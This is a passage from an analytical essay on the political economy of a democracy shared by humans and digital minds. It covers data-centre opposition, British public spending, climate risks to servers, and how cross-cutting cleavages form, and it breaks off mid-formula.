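Humans have shared farmland before with another large population of workers, horses and mules. Around 1915, American farms and cities had about 26 million of them, and feeding them took roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. People did not go hungry, because land was plentiful and the animals' work added more to the harvest than they ate. As tractors replaced the animals, most of that land became available for other crops.

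Many farmers saw the switch from horses to tractors as a loss, because they had sold oats and hay to horse owners and tractors ran on petrol. In the 1920s, the Horse Association of America campaigned against the tractor partly by arguing that it was destroying the market for farmers' crops. So those who defended horses were mostly people who made money from them. Humans who sold electricity or leased land to digital minds might take their side for the same reason. But horse owners would have kept fewer horses if they had needed the land to feed their families, whereas digital citizens with money and votes would not give up land so easily.

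African herders and farmers are a closer comparison, since both groups are people with claims of their own. The economists Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn studied them in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa* (2020), using records of rainfall and violence from 1989 to 2018. Traditionally, farmers grow crops on the shared land in the wet season, and herders bring their animals to graze there in the dry season, after the harvest. When drought leaves too little grass on their own territory, herders may arrive before the harvest.

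McGuirk and Nunn find that low rainfall on herders' land leads to more violence in neighbouring areas. The violence occurs mainly where people farm, and in the wet season rather than the dry season. Development aid does little to reduce it, but the effect is smaller where herders have more power in national government.

Digital minds and humans could share a grid in a similar way. Data centres could do most of their work at night or when the wind is strong, and leave the evening peak to human households. This might work for years and then fail during a long heatwave. The finding on political power suggests that giving both groups a say can make a shortage less dangerous, which is encouraging for a shared democracy. It is not proof, because countries that include herders in government may differ in other ways, such as having better courts. The study also measures violence rather than how people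 vote.

### Who opposes data centres today

Americans already vote on whether to provide land, water and electricity for computers. In March 2026, 71 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed, while 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power station, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Half of those against data centres mentioned their use of resources; 18 per cent of opponents named water and 18 per cent named energy. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

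State and local governments in the US have moved quickly to pause new data centres. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that in July New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, which lasts up to a year and covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts. Texas also paused permits for large data centres that summer. In Colorado, at least 18 towns and cities have passed their own moratoria, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). When some New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", but the state's incoming governor has since promised to pause new projects on her first day in office.

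On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where a company was already building a large data centre. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure there, and that a councillor feared it would drive away the project and its tax revenue.

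These disputes divide people only somewhat by place and party. In Gallup's survey, opposition ranged from 63 per cent in the West to 76 per cent in the Midwest. Among Democrats, 56 per cent were strongly opposed, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans, though majorities of both were against. Gallup found no meaningful difference by income or race. Exposure to data centres may be less equal, since Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that companies are more likely to build them in communities of colour. Some places also have more to gain. Colorado's incoming governor sees data centres as a possible source of jobs in towns that are losing their coal power stations.

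Most human voters, across party lines, oppose data centres, which are what digital minds would need most. This counts against the view that shared interests would keep humans divided. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

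Using AI does not seem to soften opposition to local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of heavy users opposed a local data centre in the summer, compared with 64 per cent of people who never used AI, even though heavy users were much less likely to think that AI would be bad for the country. People who trade with digital minds might likewise object to living near the data centres that run them.

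Voters who oppose data centres, however, are objecting to companies, and often to secrecy, noise or tax breaks, but not yet to other citizens. In a democracy that included digital minds, a moratorium could leave some citizens with nowhere to live, rather than delaying an investment as it does today. Some human voters might then change their minds, as they might if a town banned housing for a religious minority. Opinion on local data centres can also change quickly. Annenberg found that opposition rose from 49 per cent in the spring to 61 per cent by the summer, while views of AI in general hardly changed.

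The surveys are even less informative about how digital citizens would vote. Many of the November measures cap a data centre's power, typically at 25 megawatts. That would limit a site to about 16,700 digital residents in the middle case, but it would allow nearly 21 million in the low case. The cap could therefore leave digital citizens severely short of housing or not constrain them at all, and how much they cared about it might depend on which was true.

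Digital minds might also disagree with one another about limits on new data centres. National Law Review points out that such limits protect existing data centres from competition and may let them charge higher rents. A digital citizen that owned its servers could therefore profit from the limits, just as a homeowner can profit when the council refuses to allow new houses. One that rented its servers would pay any increase, and one that wanted to make copies of itself might have nowhere to run them.

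Local votes would also raise the question of where a digital citizen lives. If digital citizens voted where their servers stood, one 25-megawatt data centre in the middle case would have about 20 times as many residents as Harwood. The law professor Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse* that local permission is one of the last things ordinary people can withhold from the owners of AI, although a national government could override it. Neighbours would have to approve the first data centre that housed digital citizens, but those citizens might then have enough votes to approve a second.

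## What each group would want from public budgets

A government can permit a data centre at little cost, but it must fund hospitals and pensions every year. In Britain, about half of public spending goes on services that a being without a body can't use. A digital taxpayer might reasonably ask what it gets in return for funding these services, and a human taxpayer might ask the same about paying for a digital mind's backups.

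### Britain's budget, line by line

HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* sorts British public spending by purpose. Services cost £1,228 billion in the year to March 2026, and the table shows each main category's share of that total. The last column assumes that digital citizens vote and pay tax but that nobody has yet changed the rules to suit them.

| Spending | £ billion | Share | What a digital citizen would gain |
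|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 258 | 21% | Indirect, through human workers, customers and relatives |
| Pensions | 155 | 13% | Only pays, at least for decades |
| Disability benefits and social care | 122 | 10% | Only pays |
| Schools and nurseries | 104 | 8% | Indirect, through skilled human workers |
| Income support | 102 | 8% | Direct, if it is poor and may claim |
| Defence | 65 | 5% | Direct |
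| Transport | 49 | 4% | Indirect, through deliveries of hardware and visits from technicians |
| Research outside health and defence | 15 | 1% | Direct, if it lowers the cost of computing |
| Debt interest | 130 | 11% | Direct, if it owns government bonds |

Health, pensions, disability benefits, social care and schools together cost £639 billion, or about £9,100 for each of Britain's roughly 70 million people. Almost none of this money would reach a digital citizen directly.

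A digital mind's pension eligibility would depend on how the law counts age. A mind created today would qualify in the 2090s if the law counts calendar years, but in under a month if it counts years of experience and the mind runs a thousand times faster than a human.

Digital minds' indirect gains from health spending would vary a lot. A digital mind that pays humans to repair its servers loses money when those workers are ill, and an emulation whose daughter is still biological has the same reason as any parent to want a good hospital. A digital mind that works only for other digital minds, and has no human friends, gains very little from human health care. Digital citizens would therefore disagree with one another about health spending.

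Defence might matter more to digital citizens than to humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's production, but one who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep the production. That makes digital citizens a more tempting target. They might want more spending on computer security and less on warships, although humans need some of that security too, since their banks and hospitals run on computers.

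### What digital citizens would ask for

The nearest digital counterpart to health care is guaranteed running time, and its cost depends on the size of the mind. Suppose electricity costs 15p per kilowatt-hour, and a chip with its share of a server costs £25,000 and lasts five years. A mind that fills one chip and uses 1,500 watts then costs about £7,000 a year, of which £2,000 is electricity. If a thousand small minds share the chip, each costs about £7 a year, while a mind that needs eight chips costs about £56,000. The state could afford to guarantee running time to every small mind, but it would struggle to do the same for the largest.

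A guarantee would also have to specify a speed, because a mind running at half speed needs about half the hardware. The state might guarantee six hours a day at human speed and let citizens buy more time. That would cost about £1,750 a year for each mind that needs a whole chip, if four such minds took turns on one.

Backups would be much cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's most advanced AIs might reasonably spend about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running budget on storing enough information to revive it one day. For a mind that costs £7,000 a year to run, that would be £7 a year. Ideally, a developer would store a system's full state whenever it stops running. If that costs too much, Bostrom and Shulman would accept keeping the original model and a record of everything that later affected it, so that somebody could recreate the final state exactly.

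The cheaper method would suit a digital citizen badly, because recreating a mind after fifty years of life would mean running all fifty years again, including any years of misery. Digital citizens would probably demand regular full copies. They would also want a promise that someone will run the copy, since a mind in permanent storage is not obviously better off than a dead one. Stored citizens can't vote, so citizens who aren't in storage would decide whether to pay for waking them.

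Hardware replacement seems to need less help from the state than health care does. One reason governments pay for health care is that private insurers avoid people who are already ill, or charge them more. A digital mind can move from a failing chip to a new one, which leaves it with no existing illness for insurers to avoid. Chip failures are also fairly predictable across a large data centre, so private insurance should work well for any mind that can afford the premium. The public service would mainly help minds that earn too little to pay, or that run only on a type of chip nobody makes any more.

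Protection from deletion would require inspectors as well as laws. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing. They think digital minds may need services like those that protect children from abuse. Britain spends £18 billion a year on social services for families and children. To limit the intrusion, they suggest a digital inspector that searches the whole machine, reports whether a crime is taking place, and discards its memory of everything else. Some humans would still object to having an inspector in their computers, however little it cost.

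Digital citizens might also ask for compensation. Bostrom and Shulman argue that early AIs may deserve something for the restrictions that humans placed on them for public safety, or for the great benefits they brought. Developers could store these systems and pay them later, once it is safe. British taxpayers already pay compensation for other past wrongs. HM Treasury's figures include payments to people infected by contaminated blood and to sub-postmasters harmed by the Post Office's Horizon computer system. Human voters might accept a digital claim of this kind more readily than a permanent subsidy because the payments would eventually end.

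### Equal cash, equal services and equal benefit

A state that wanted to treat human and digital citizens equally would have to decide what to equalise. Suppose the cost of running a digital mind falls from £7,000 to £700, which would take about seven years if the whole cost fell as quickly as chips' energy efficiency improves. Suppose also that a government has £9,800 to spend on one human and one digital citizen. The human needs £9,100 of services, the present British average, and the digital citizen needs £700 of running time.

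| Rule | Human gets | Digital citizen gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal services: each gets the services it needs | £9,100 | £700 |
| Equal cash | £4,900 | £4,900 |
| Most benefit per pound | £0 | £9,800 |

Equal services cover both citizens' needs in full, but the government spends 13 times as much on the human. Equal cash pays for just over half of what the human needs and seven times what the digital citizen needs. The last rule gives the digital side everything, for the same reason as in the basic-income example.

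Two politicians could both promise "equal benefit" and produce opposite budgets, because the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean that each citizen should end up equally well provided for, in which case most of the money goes to those who are expensive to support, as it does under equal services. Shulman and Bostrom use it to mean that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, which sends the money to those who are cheap to support.

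Britain's health service already uses something like the second meaning. For many years the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the English health service on what to pay for, has generally approved treatments only if they cost less than about £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained. At £700 a year, £30,000 would run a digital mind for over 40 years. If the institute had one budget for treatments and running time, and valued a year of human life and a year of digital life equally, it would fund running time before almost any treatment.

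Bostrom and Shulman say that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. One of their examples is giving a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, and that reasoning would put the digital citizen first. Their other grounds for unequal treatment would help humans more. These include special duties to one's family, and practical reasons such as discouraging people from mass-producing copies.

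Providing services in kind would avoid part of this dispute. Everybody can use cash, but a digital citizen can't use a hip replacement and so wouldn't claim one. Humans would likewise have no reason to claim running time unless they could sell it to digital minds, in which case the allowance would soon function as cash.

Another reason humans would prefer services is that their needs are so uneven. Britain spends about £3,700 a year on health per person, but someone with cancer may need many times that. A cheque for £3,700 would leave healthy people with money to spare and uninsured sick people in debt. A digital mind's costs vary less from year to year, so many digital citizens would probably choose the cheque, as might healthy young humans.

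### Who would pay

If every citizen paid the same amount of tax, a larger digital population would make human services cheaper for each taxpayer. With *n* digital citizens for every human, each citizen's share of the £639 billion is £9,100/(1 + *n*) a year. That is £4,550 if the two populations are equal, £910 with nine digital citizens per human, and £91 with 99. As a digital majority grew, it could more easily vote to abolish human health care, but each member would save less tax by doing so.

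The arithmetic is less reassuring if digital citizens are poor. Minds that cost £7 a year to run might earn little more than that, in which case they could not pay £91. In Korinek's simplest model, where machines own no land and compete until they earn only their upkeep, most of the tax would have to come from landowners. If the landowners were human, digital voters would have no reason to resent human hospitals, since they would not be paying for them. But they might ask why the landowners did not also pay for digital minds' running time.

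Digital citizens who earned well or owned property would be taxed to help pay for human health care. Their reaction might depend on how visible the tax was, since voters respond most to stakes they can see. A "human health levy" listed on every digital payslip would invite a campaign against it. The same amount collected through a general income tax might draw little notice, as childless people's taxes for schools mostly do.

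Humans could avoid depending on digital taxpayers if they kept enough wealth. Bostrom and Shulman see a plausible case for humans controlling about 10 per cent of all natural resources and wealth, spread widely among them, though they think the case for smaller shares is stronger. In a much richer economy, a tax on that 10 per cent could pay for every human hospital, and a digital majority would only have to leave human property alone. But if a few humans held most of the wealth, poorer humans would depend on rich ones instead, and humans would argue over hospital funding mainly with each other.

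### Old voters and other people's schools

Human electorates already contain groups that pay for services they don't use. The most studied question about such groups is whether places with more old people spend less on schools. Poterba used figures from 48 American states for 1961, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in *Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (1997). He compared each state with itself over time, after removing changes common to all states, and controlled for income, federal aid and several other differences.

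Poterba found that a 10 per cent rise in the elderly share of a state's population (for example, from 10 to 11 per cent) was associated with a fall of about 2.5 per cent in school spending per child. Spending on things other than schools tended to rise, so the fall did not simply reflect lower public spending in general. But when Poterba also controlled for the share of people living in cities, the effect on school spending fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant.

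Poterba also estimated that spending per child was about 0.6 per cent lower for each percentage point by which the non-white share of children exceeded the non-white share of the elderly. The margin of error on this estimate includes zero, so the evidence is weaker than his abstract implies when it describes the effect of an elderly population as particularly large where old and young come from different racial groups. Non-school spending rose significantly with the racial gap, which fits the idea that voters moved money away from children of other races. Poterba also cites a newspaper report that elderly white voters in Holyoke, Massachusetts, supported programmes for white children but not for others.

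Later studies with more local data found less conflict between age groups. In *Intergenerational conflict reconsidered*, Ladd and Murray (2001) used a national panel of counties and could not distinguish the direct effect of elderly households on school spending from zero. They thought the elderly might still affect spending through where they live. If retired people cluster in counties with few children, other counties have more children to educate per taxpayer.

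*Education Spending in an Aging America* (Harris, Evans and Schwab, 2001) found that a growing elderly share of the population had only a modest negative effect on school spending at the district level, but tended to reduce spending by the state. A possible explanation is that old homeowners believe good local schools raise the price of their houses, while state spending on schools elsewhere does not. A digital citizen who owned houses rented to human families might vote to fund the local school for the same reason.

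These studies are hard to reconcile partly because old people choose where to live, as Figlio and Fletcher (2010) point out in *Suburbanization, Demographic Change and the Consequences for School Finance*. A town with poor schools may attract pensioners because its taxes are low. The racial pattern may be more robust than the age pattern. PolicyLink's *Bridging the Racial Generation Gap Is Key to America's Economic Future* reports that Ladd and Murray's county data also show lower spending per child where the racial gap between old and young is wider. PolicyLink is an advocacy group, and the correlation doesn't prove that voters' attitudes cause the lower spending.

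Opinion surveys find a clearer effect of age. Using a 1996 survey of 14 rich countries, Busemeyer, Goerres and Weschle found in *Attitudes towards redistributive spending in an era of demographic ageing* (2009) that age predicted people's views on education spending better than income did, though the importance of age varied a good deal between countries. Even when age groups clearly differ, their views can overlap considerably. In an American survey that Poterba cites, 77 per cent of people under 30 wanted more federal money for schools, but so did 47 per cent of those over 70.

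Ethnic divisions seem to affect services that everyone uses, too. Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (1999), in *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions*, found that American cities that were more ethnically mixed spent a smaller share of their budgets on schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection. They suggest that groups want different things from the city, or value a service less when other groups also use it. An electorate of humans and digital minds might likewise neglect things that both need, such as the power grid. But ethnically mixed cities differ from others in many ways, and the study could not control for all of them.

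This evidence suggests that a group's lack of need for a service has a small effect on government spending, and that the effect may be larger when the users also seem like outsiders. Digital citizens would differ from human patients about as much as one voter can differ from another. But unlike schoolchildren, human patients could vote on funding for the services they use. How much that helped them would depend on how many humans there were.

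Poterba also found that when a state's share of school-age children rose by 10 per cent, spending per child fell by about 10 per cent, so roughly the same total was divided among more children. He advises caution because his method ignores nationwide changes, and American school budgets did grow during the baby boom. If budgets for digital minds' running time followed the same pattern, doubling the digital population would halve what each mind received, unless the extra votes changed the budget.

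### Expecting to need a hospital

Young taxpayers support pensions and hospitals partly because they expect to need them one day. They also have parents and grandparents who need help now and would otherwise turn to them for money. Most digital minds will never need a hospital or have relatives in one, so neither reason would lead them to support hospital funding.

Old people who pay for schools are a better comparison, because they don't need primary schools, just as a digital mind doesn't need hospitals. Their support shows that people can back a service they don't expect to use. But they once went to school themselves, many have grandchildren, and some own houses whose value depends on the local schools. Poterba adds that educated children may commit fewer crimes, which benefits everyone nearby. A digital mind might have none of these reasons, or only a weaker version of one. For example,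 it might feel that it owed humans something because it had learned most of what it knows from their writing.

How long people have lived in a place may matter too. Poterba's estimates suggest that the share of elderly residents would have almost no effect on school spending if all of a state's residents had lived there for at least five years, and about twice the average effect if only half had. These estimates are too imprecise to rely on, but if the pattern is real, a digital citizen that had worked with the same human neighbours for twenty years might be more willing than a copy made last week to vote to fund their hospital.

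Uploaded humans, who are emulations of particular people's brains, are the main exception. Bostrom and Shulman think uploading could count as survival, much like waking from a coma. An upload would remember being ill, and might have a husband in a care home and children at school. Its interest in human services could last for decades, but would fade as those relatives died or uploaded too.

People who plan to upload would have a stake in digital services before they needed them. If a tenth of Britain's population expected to upload, about seven million humans would have the same reason to support guaranteed running time that a 40-year-old worker has to support pensions. Digital minds that were never human would have no similar reason to support hospitals, unless they expected to acquire biological bodies.

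If uploading became safe, it might become a medical treatment. A dying patient whose care cost £30,000 a year might live on as an upload for £7,000, saving the health service money. Patients who believed that they would survive the procedure might demand it from the state. Those who believed that the upload would be somebody else would see the procedure as death. They would want to keep their hospital beds, and might suspect that digital taxpayers favoured uploading because it cost less than hospital care.

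## What each group would want from climate and environmental policy

People bear much of the burden of clean air and a stable climate outside government budgets, through higher electricity prices, slower building permits and bans on cheaper practices. Digital citizens might get little in return. Shulman and Bostrom's point that pollution and disease need not harm digital minds is about welfare, but it also suggests why digital minds might oppose environmental rules. Rules on exhaust fumes, pesticide residues and the habitat of rare newts would make power and land more expensive for digital minds, which have no lungs or stomachs to protect and may not care whether the newts survive.

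Digital minds run on hardware, which can overheat, corrode and flood. Whether digital citizens would vote against environmental protection depends a good deal on how cheaply they could avoid these dangers on their own.

### What a server can stand

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so a data centre must keep moving cool air or liquid past its chips. European Union rules define four classes of server by the conditions they should work in. The most delicate class needs intake air between 15 and 32°C, and the hardiest tolerates 5 to 45°C. The recommended range for all four is only 18 to 27°C. Relative humidity must be at least 8 per cent and at most 80 to 90 per cent, depending on the class.

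Herrlin (2021) explains in *Computer Server Selection Guidelines for Energy Efficiency and Decarbonization in Data Centers* that long spells outside the recommended range can make a server less reliable and shorten its life, while leaving the wider allowable range risks catastrophic failure. Some operators run their data centres warmer than recommended but within the allowable range. ASHRAE (2025), the American engineering society behind the temperature guidelines, cites reports that Facebook ran data centres at 29.4°C and that Microsoft set one in Dublin to 35°C. Warmer rooms save money because most cooling equipment becomes 1 to 3 per cent more efficient for each extra degree Fahrenheit.

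These figures allow a rough estimate of what climate change would cost a digital citizen. The middle-case mind uses 1,500 watts, and suppose 300 of those are for cooling. If 2°C of warming outdoors reduces cooling efficiency as much as keeping the room 2°C colder, the mind needs another 11 to 32 watts. At 15p per kilowatt-hour, that adds £14 to £43 a year to a running cost of about £7,000. Few humans could offset the effects of 2°C of warming for so little money. However, the estimate is for an average year and doesn't account for the worst days, when data centres tend to fail.

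### London on 19 July 2022

On 19 July 2022, London reached 40°C and at least three organisations lost computing capacity there. One was the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), which published a review of the failure. Its two data centres had coped with 37°C the day before. On the 19th, the air conditioning at Guy's kept cutting out, and within an hour and a half the data centre was at 50.3°C, too hot for even the most heat-tolerant class of server. St Thomas' recorded 36.2°C, below its equipment's limit of 40°C, but its storage still failed. The trust suspects a combination of old equipment, dry air and heat, but could not work out how much each contributed.

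Each data centre was the other's backup. When both failed, the hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems and went back to paper, and recovery took weeks. The trust also had to pay specialists to extract data from damaged disks. Digital citizens would probably worry more about the disks than the outage. They could resume running after an outage, but a mind might be lost permanently if its only backup was across town in the same heatwave.

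Several of Google's redundant cooling systems in London also failed at once in the extreme heat that day, and engineers switched off one data centre to prevent damage, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). Most services were back about 18 hours later. Oracle shut down some of its London equipment for the same reason, according to Computer Weekly.

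Before switching off the building, Google had stopped 42 per cent of its "preemptible" machines across the London region. Customers rent these machines cheaply and accept that Google may stop them at any time. Stopping them reduced the heat and made room for work moving out of the failing building. If digital citizens had been running on those machines, the poorest would have lost their places to richer ones moved from the failing building.

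Cooling can also fail without a heatwave. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in July 2026 a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked out the cooling at a data centre in the Netherlands, and one hall reached 44°C in about two hours. A heatwave also doesn't have to cause a failure. The hospital trust called its own outage potentially preventable, and a broken hose connector had delayed staff who were trying to spray the cooling units with water. Phoenix, Arizona, has a large cluster of data centres and regularly gets hotter than London did that day. Such heat can destroy hardware in a building designed for English summers, but it mostly adds expense in one designed for the desert.

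### How many data centres are at risk

The climate-risk company First Street studied 97 data-centre markets and found that 79 per cent of the world's capacity faces elevated risk from hazards such as floods, extreme winds and wildfires (The News International, *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure*, 2026). Hale (2026) reports in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that more than half of that capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. The magazine Rest of World estimates that about 80 per cent of data centres are in unsuitable climates, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*).

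The risk is probably lower than these figures suggest. "Elevated risk" is not a probability of failure. First Street puts Northern Virginia in its highest risk category, yet the region has more data centres than anywhere else and they work nearly all the time. Some of the unsuitable climates may be too cold rather than too hot, and cold mostly reduces cooling costs. Insurance losses are firmer evidence. Over three years, severe weather caused about a third of Zurich's losses on American data centres under construction. But an unfinished data centre may be more exposed to weather because it may not have a roof yet, and no digital minds would be running in it.

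### Four kinds of environmental policy

Digital citizens' interest in environmental protection would vary by issue, because their hardware needs some kinds of protection and not others. The table compares only material needs.

| Policy | Humans need | Digital minds need | How the needs relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Reliable harvests, bearable summers, safe coasts | Fewer extreme days, cheap electricity | Coincide, but much weaker for digital minds |
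| Local air pollution | Clean air outdoors | Clean air inside the data centre | Conflict where data centres burn fuel |
| Water and habitat | Drinking water, crops, pollinators | Cooling water at some sites | Conflict over water in dry places, otherwise mostly unrelated |
| Disaster protection | Flood defences, a working grid | Flood defences, a working grid | Coincide, except over what to protect first |

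A digital mind's vote on greenhouse gases would depend heavily on the price of clean power. If a climate law added 2p to each kilowatt-hour, a middle-case mind would pay £263 more a year to avoid warming that would cost it at most £43 in an ordinary year. On those figures it should vote against the law, unless it is very worried about unusually bad years. But where a solar farm is the cheapest power station to build, the same mind would vote for one even if it did not care about the climate.

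Companies that run data centres already buy a lot of low-carbon power, partly because they want a steady supply for decades. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart for the purpose. The reactor could power about half a million middle-case minds without adding smoke or much carbon. Humans and digital minds could easily agree on a purchase like that, but they might disagree about Amazon's contract with Susquehanna, a Pennsylvania nuclear station that was already running. If a data centre takes existing clean power, power plants may have to burn more gas to supply other customers.

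Local air pollution divides the two groups more sharply. In 2024, xAI opened a data centre in Memphis before the grid could fully supply it, so the company ran gas turbines on site. Campaigners counted 35 turbines the following spring, before the county had issued a permit for any of them, though it later permitted 15. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog and can make asthma worse. If digital citizens had lived in the data centre, a ban on the turbines would have cut off part of their power but given the people nearby cleaner air. Other operators also plan to burn gas on site, so many more towns could face the same choice.

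Dirty air can harm hardware too. ASHRAE's *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* gives separate recommended conditions for data centres with high levels of pollutants. Some gases corrode the copper and silver in circuits, but the worst of these contain sulphur, and natural gas contains very little sulphur. Digital citizens might therefore support a rule against coal smoke and oppose one against gas turbines. They could also filter the air in their own building, which humans can't do for a whole city. One compromise would be to fit the turbines with catalysts, which can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The two groups would then argue about who pays for the catalysts and how long the data centre has to wait for them.

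Conflict over water should ease as hardware becomes able to tolerate more heat. Microsoft's hotter Dublin data centre was part of a plan to cut water use by 95 per cent, and Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu* reports that the newest liquid-cooled servers accept coolant at up to 45°C. Coolant that warm can release its heat into the outside air on most days without evaporating any water.

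Disputes over habitat seem less likely to divide humans from digital minds. In the summer of 2022, France's nuclear regulator let five power stations return warmer water to rivers than is usually allowed under limits that protect fish. Digital citizens would presumably have voted for the exemption, but so would many humans who wanted to keep their fans running. Most humans don't materially need rare species either. Shulman and Bostrom include white rhinos among their examples of minorities that people protect despite the expense. People who pay to protect rhinos they will never see are acting on values that a digital mind could also hold.

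Humans and digital minds would mostly want the same protection from disasters. In Turin, temperatures of around 38°C overheated underground cables and caused repeated power cuts, according to Patria.cz. Better cables would help both groups.

Humans and digital minds might still disagree about what to protect first. Suppose a town can afford one flood wall, around either a housing estate or a 25-megawatt data centre with 16,700 digital residents. If every digital resident has a backup in another region, a flood would interrupt their lives, but it could kill human residents. Distant backups for all of them would cost about £117,000 a year, at £7 each, far less than a flood wall. But the data centre's chips would be worth over £400 million, so their owners would still want the wall, and some of those owners might be human.

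### Whether long lives make patient voters

A digital mind that expects to be running in 2200 has a selfish reason to care about the climate then, which no human voter has today. It could also give others a moral reason to care, even if they believe people have duties only to those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this view gives nobody a moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. But a long-lived digital citizen would already exist and would still be around for the damage.

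But most digital minds may not live long, because hardware owners could profit by replacing old minds with newer versions. A mind that expects to be deleted in three years has less reason than a human pensioner to worry about 2100, unless it cares what happens to its successors. Speed could also make the future feel more remote, since the next 75 years would feel like 75,000 to a mind running at a thousand times human speed.

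Interest rates could also affect what each group wants. Suppose climate damage will cost someone £1,000 in 75 years. At a real return of 2 per cent, the human saver's rate in the earlier example of human and digital prices, that person could cover the damage by investing £226 today. At the digital saver's 17 per cent, less than a penny would be enough. A patient digital citizen might therefore prefer to invest now and pay for repairs later. This is a weak argument for doing nothing, because no economy has grown that fast for 75 years and money can't bring back an extinct species. But it does suggest that long life alone would not make digital minds environmentalists.

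### Moving away, and moving to orbit

Digital citizens could leave a dangerous place far more easily than humans. If a mind's stored state takes up one terabyte, a 10-gigabit connection can send it to another continent in under 15 minutes. A mind a thousand times larger would need about nine days, which is too long for most flood warnings, so it would have to keep a recent copy elsewhere. Either mind would also need a free chip at its destination. In a large evacuation there might not be enough chips, as happened with those preemptible machines in London.

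A digital mind that can move elsewhere has less reason to pay to protect the place where it is running. Its safety depends on having at least two places to run that are unlikely to fail together, and on the cables between them. Humans who rent their homes and expect to move are in a slightly similar position. Digital citizens who own their servers would be more like homeowners, because they would have to leave their property behind if they moved.

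Data centres in orbit would make digital minds even less dependent on Earth's environment. Google announced in 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. Sunlight in a suitable orbit is almost continuous, so about 4.5 square metres of solar panel could power a middle-case mind that would need 150 square metres of solar farm on the ground. There is no air to carry heat away, but about 2 square metres of panel facing cold space could radiate it. Launch costs are the main obstacle, and others include radiation damage and the difficulty of replacing broken chips.

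Digital citizens in orbit would not use a town's aquifer or need turbines beside its houses, so the town's residents would have much less to object to. They would have their own material interests, such as cheap launches and less space debris. In a vote on the Memphis turbines, they could side with the people who breathe the exhaust without giving anything up, but they would also have no material stake in protecting the town from floods.

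## Whether the disputes would merge, and which issues could cut across them

A digital citizen in orbit could vote with the people of Memphis on gas turbines and against them on hospital funding. If many citizens of both kinds switched sides like this, a different majority would form on each question, but if hardly anyone did, the same two groups would oppose each other over budgets, energy, land and the environment.

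### How separate issues become one

Issues merge most simply when the same people gain from each. A digital citizen that rents its server and pays income tax would probably want cheap power, more data centres and a smaller health budget. A human with no land, an illness and a data centre next door would want the opposite on all three. But a digital citizen that owns its server profits from limits on new data centres, and one that earns only its upkeep pays little towards hospitals, so it has less reason to oppose spending on them. The difference in needs therefore makes the issues more likely to merge, though some citizens' interests would still cut across them.

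Parties can also merge separate disputes. Four yes-or-no issues allow 16 combinations of positions, but a contest between two parties offers voters only two. A human who wants both more power stations and well-funded hospitals may have to vote for a party that supports only one of them, and may later adopt the party's view on the other. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found evidence of this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). When an issue became prominent in a campaign, voters more often adopted the position of a politician they already supported than switched to one who agreed with them. The issues need not be related. Democratic and Republican voters in the United States held similar views on abortion in the early 1970s, then moved apart over the following decades after party leaders took opposite sides.

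Once the packages settle, a social trait can come to predict which one a person chooses. Hooghe and Marks measure a cleavage by how over-represented a group is among a party's voters. They find that education now structures voting in Western Europe for green and libertarian parties on one side and traditional and nationalist parties on the other. Social traits separate these two groups of voters far more than they separate centre-left voters from centre-right voters. Graduates tend to earn more than other people, but they need the same food and hospitals, which suggests that a trait can organise politics without any great difference in what people need to stay alive.

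### One vote on power stations

Suppose 60 humans and 40 digital citizens vote on a plan to build more power stations, and 25 per cent of the humans and 75 per cent of the digital citizens support it.

| | In favour | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Digital citizens | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The plan loses. If its supporters formed a party, two-thirds of the party's voters would be digital minds, compared with 40 per cent of the electorate.

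In *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970), Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how far two divisions cross-cut. The index is the chance that two citizens picked at random share exactly one of two traits, which here are their kind and their vote. In this case, 975 pairs are the same kind but vote differently (15 × 45 + 30 × 10), and 900 pairs are different kinds but vote the same way (15 × 30 + 45 × 10). The index is therefore 1,875 out of 4,950 possible pairs, or 0.379.

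Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, gives the formula for a large electorate. If *p* is the share of the electorate in each group, then

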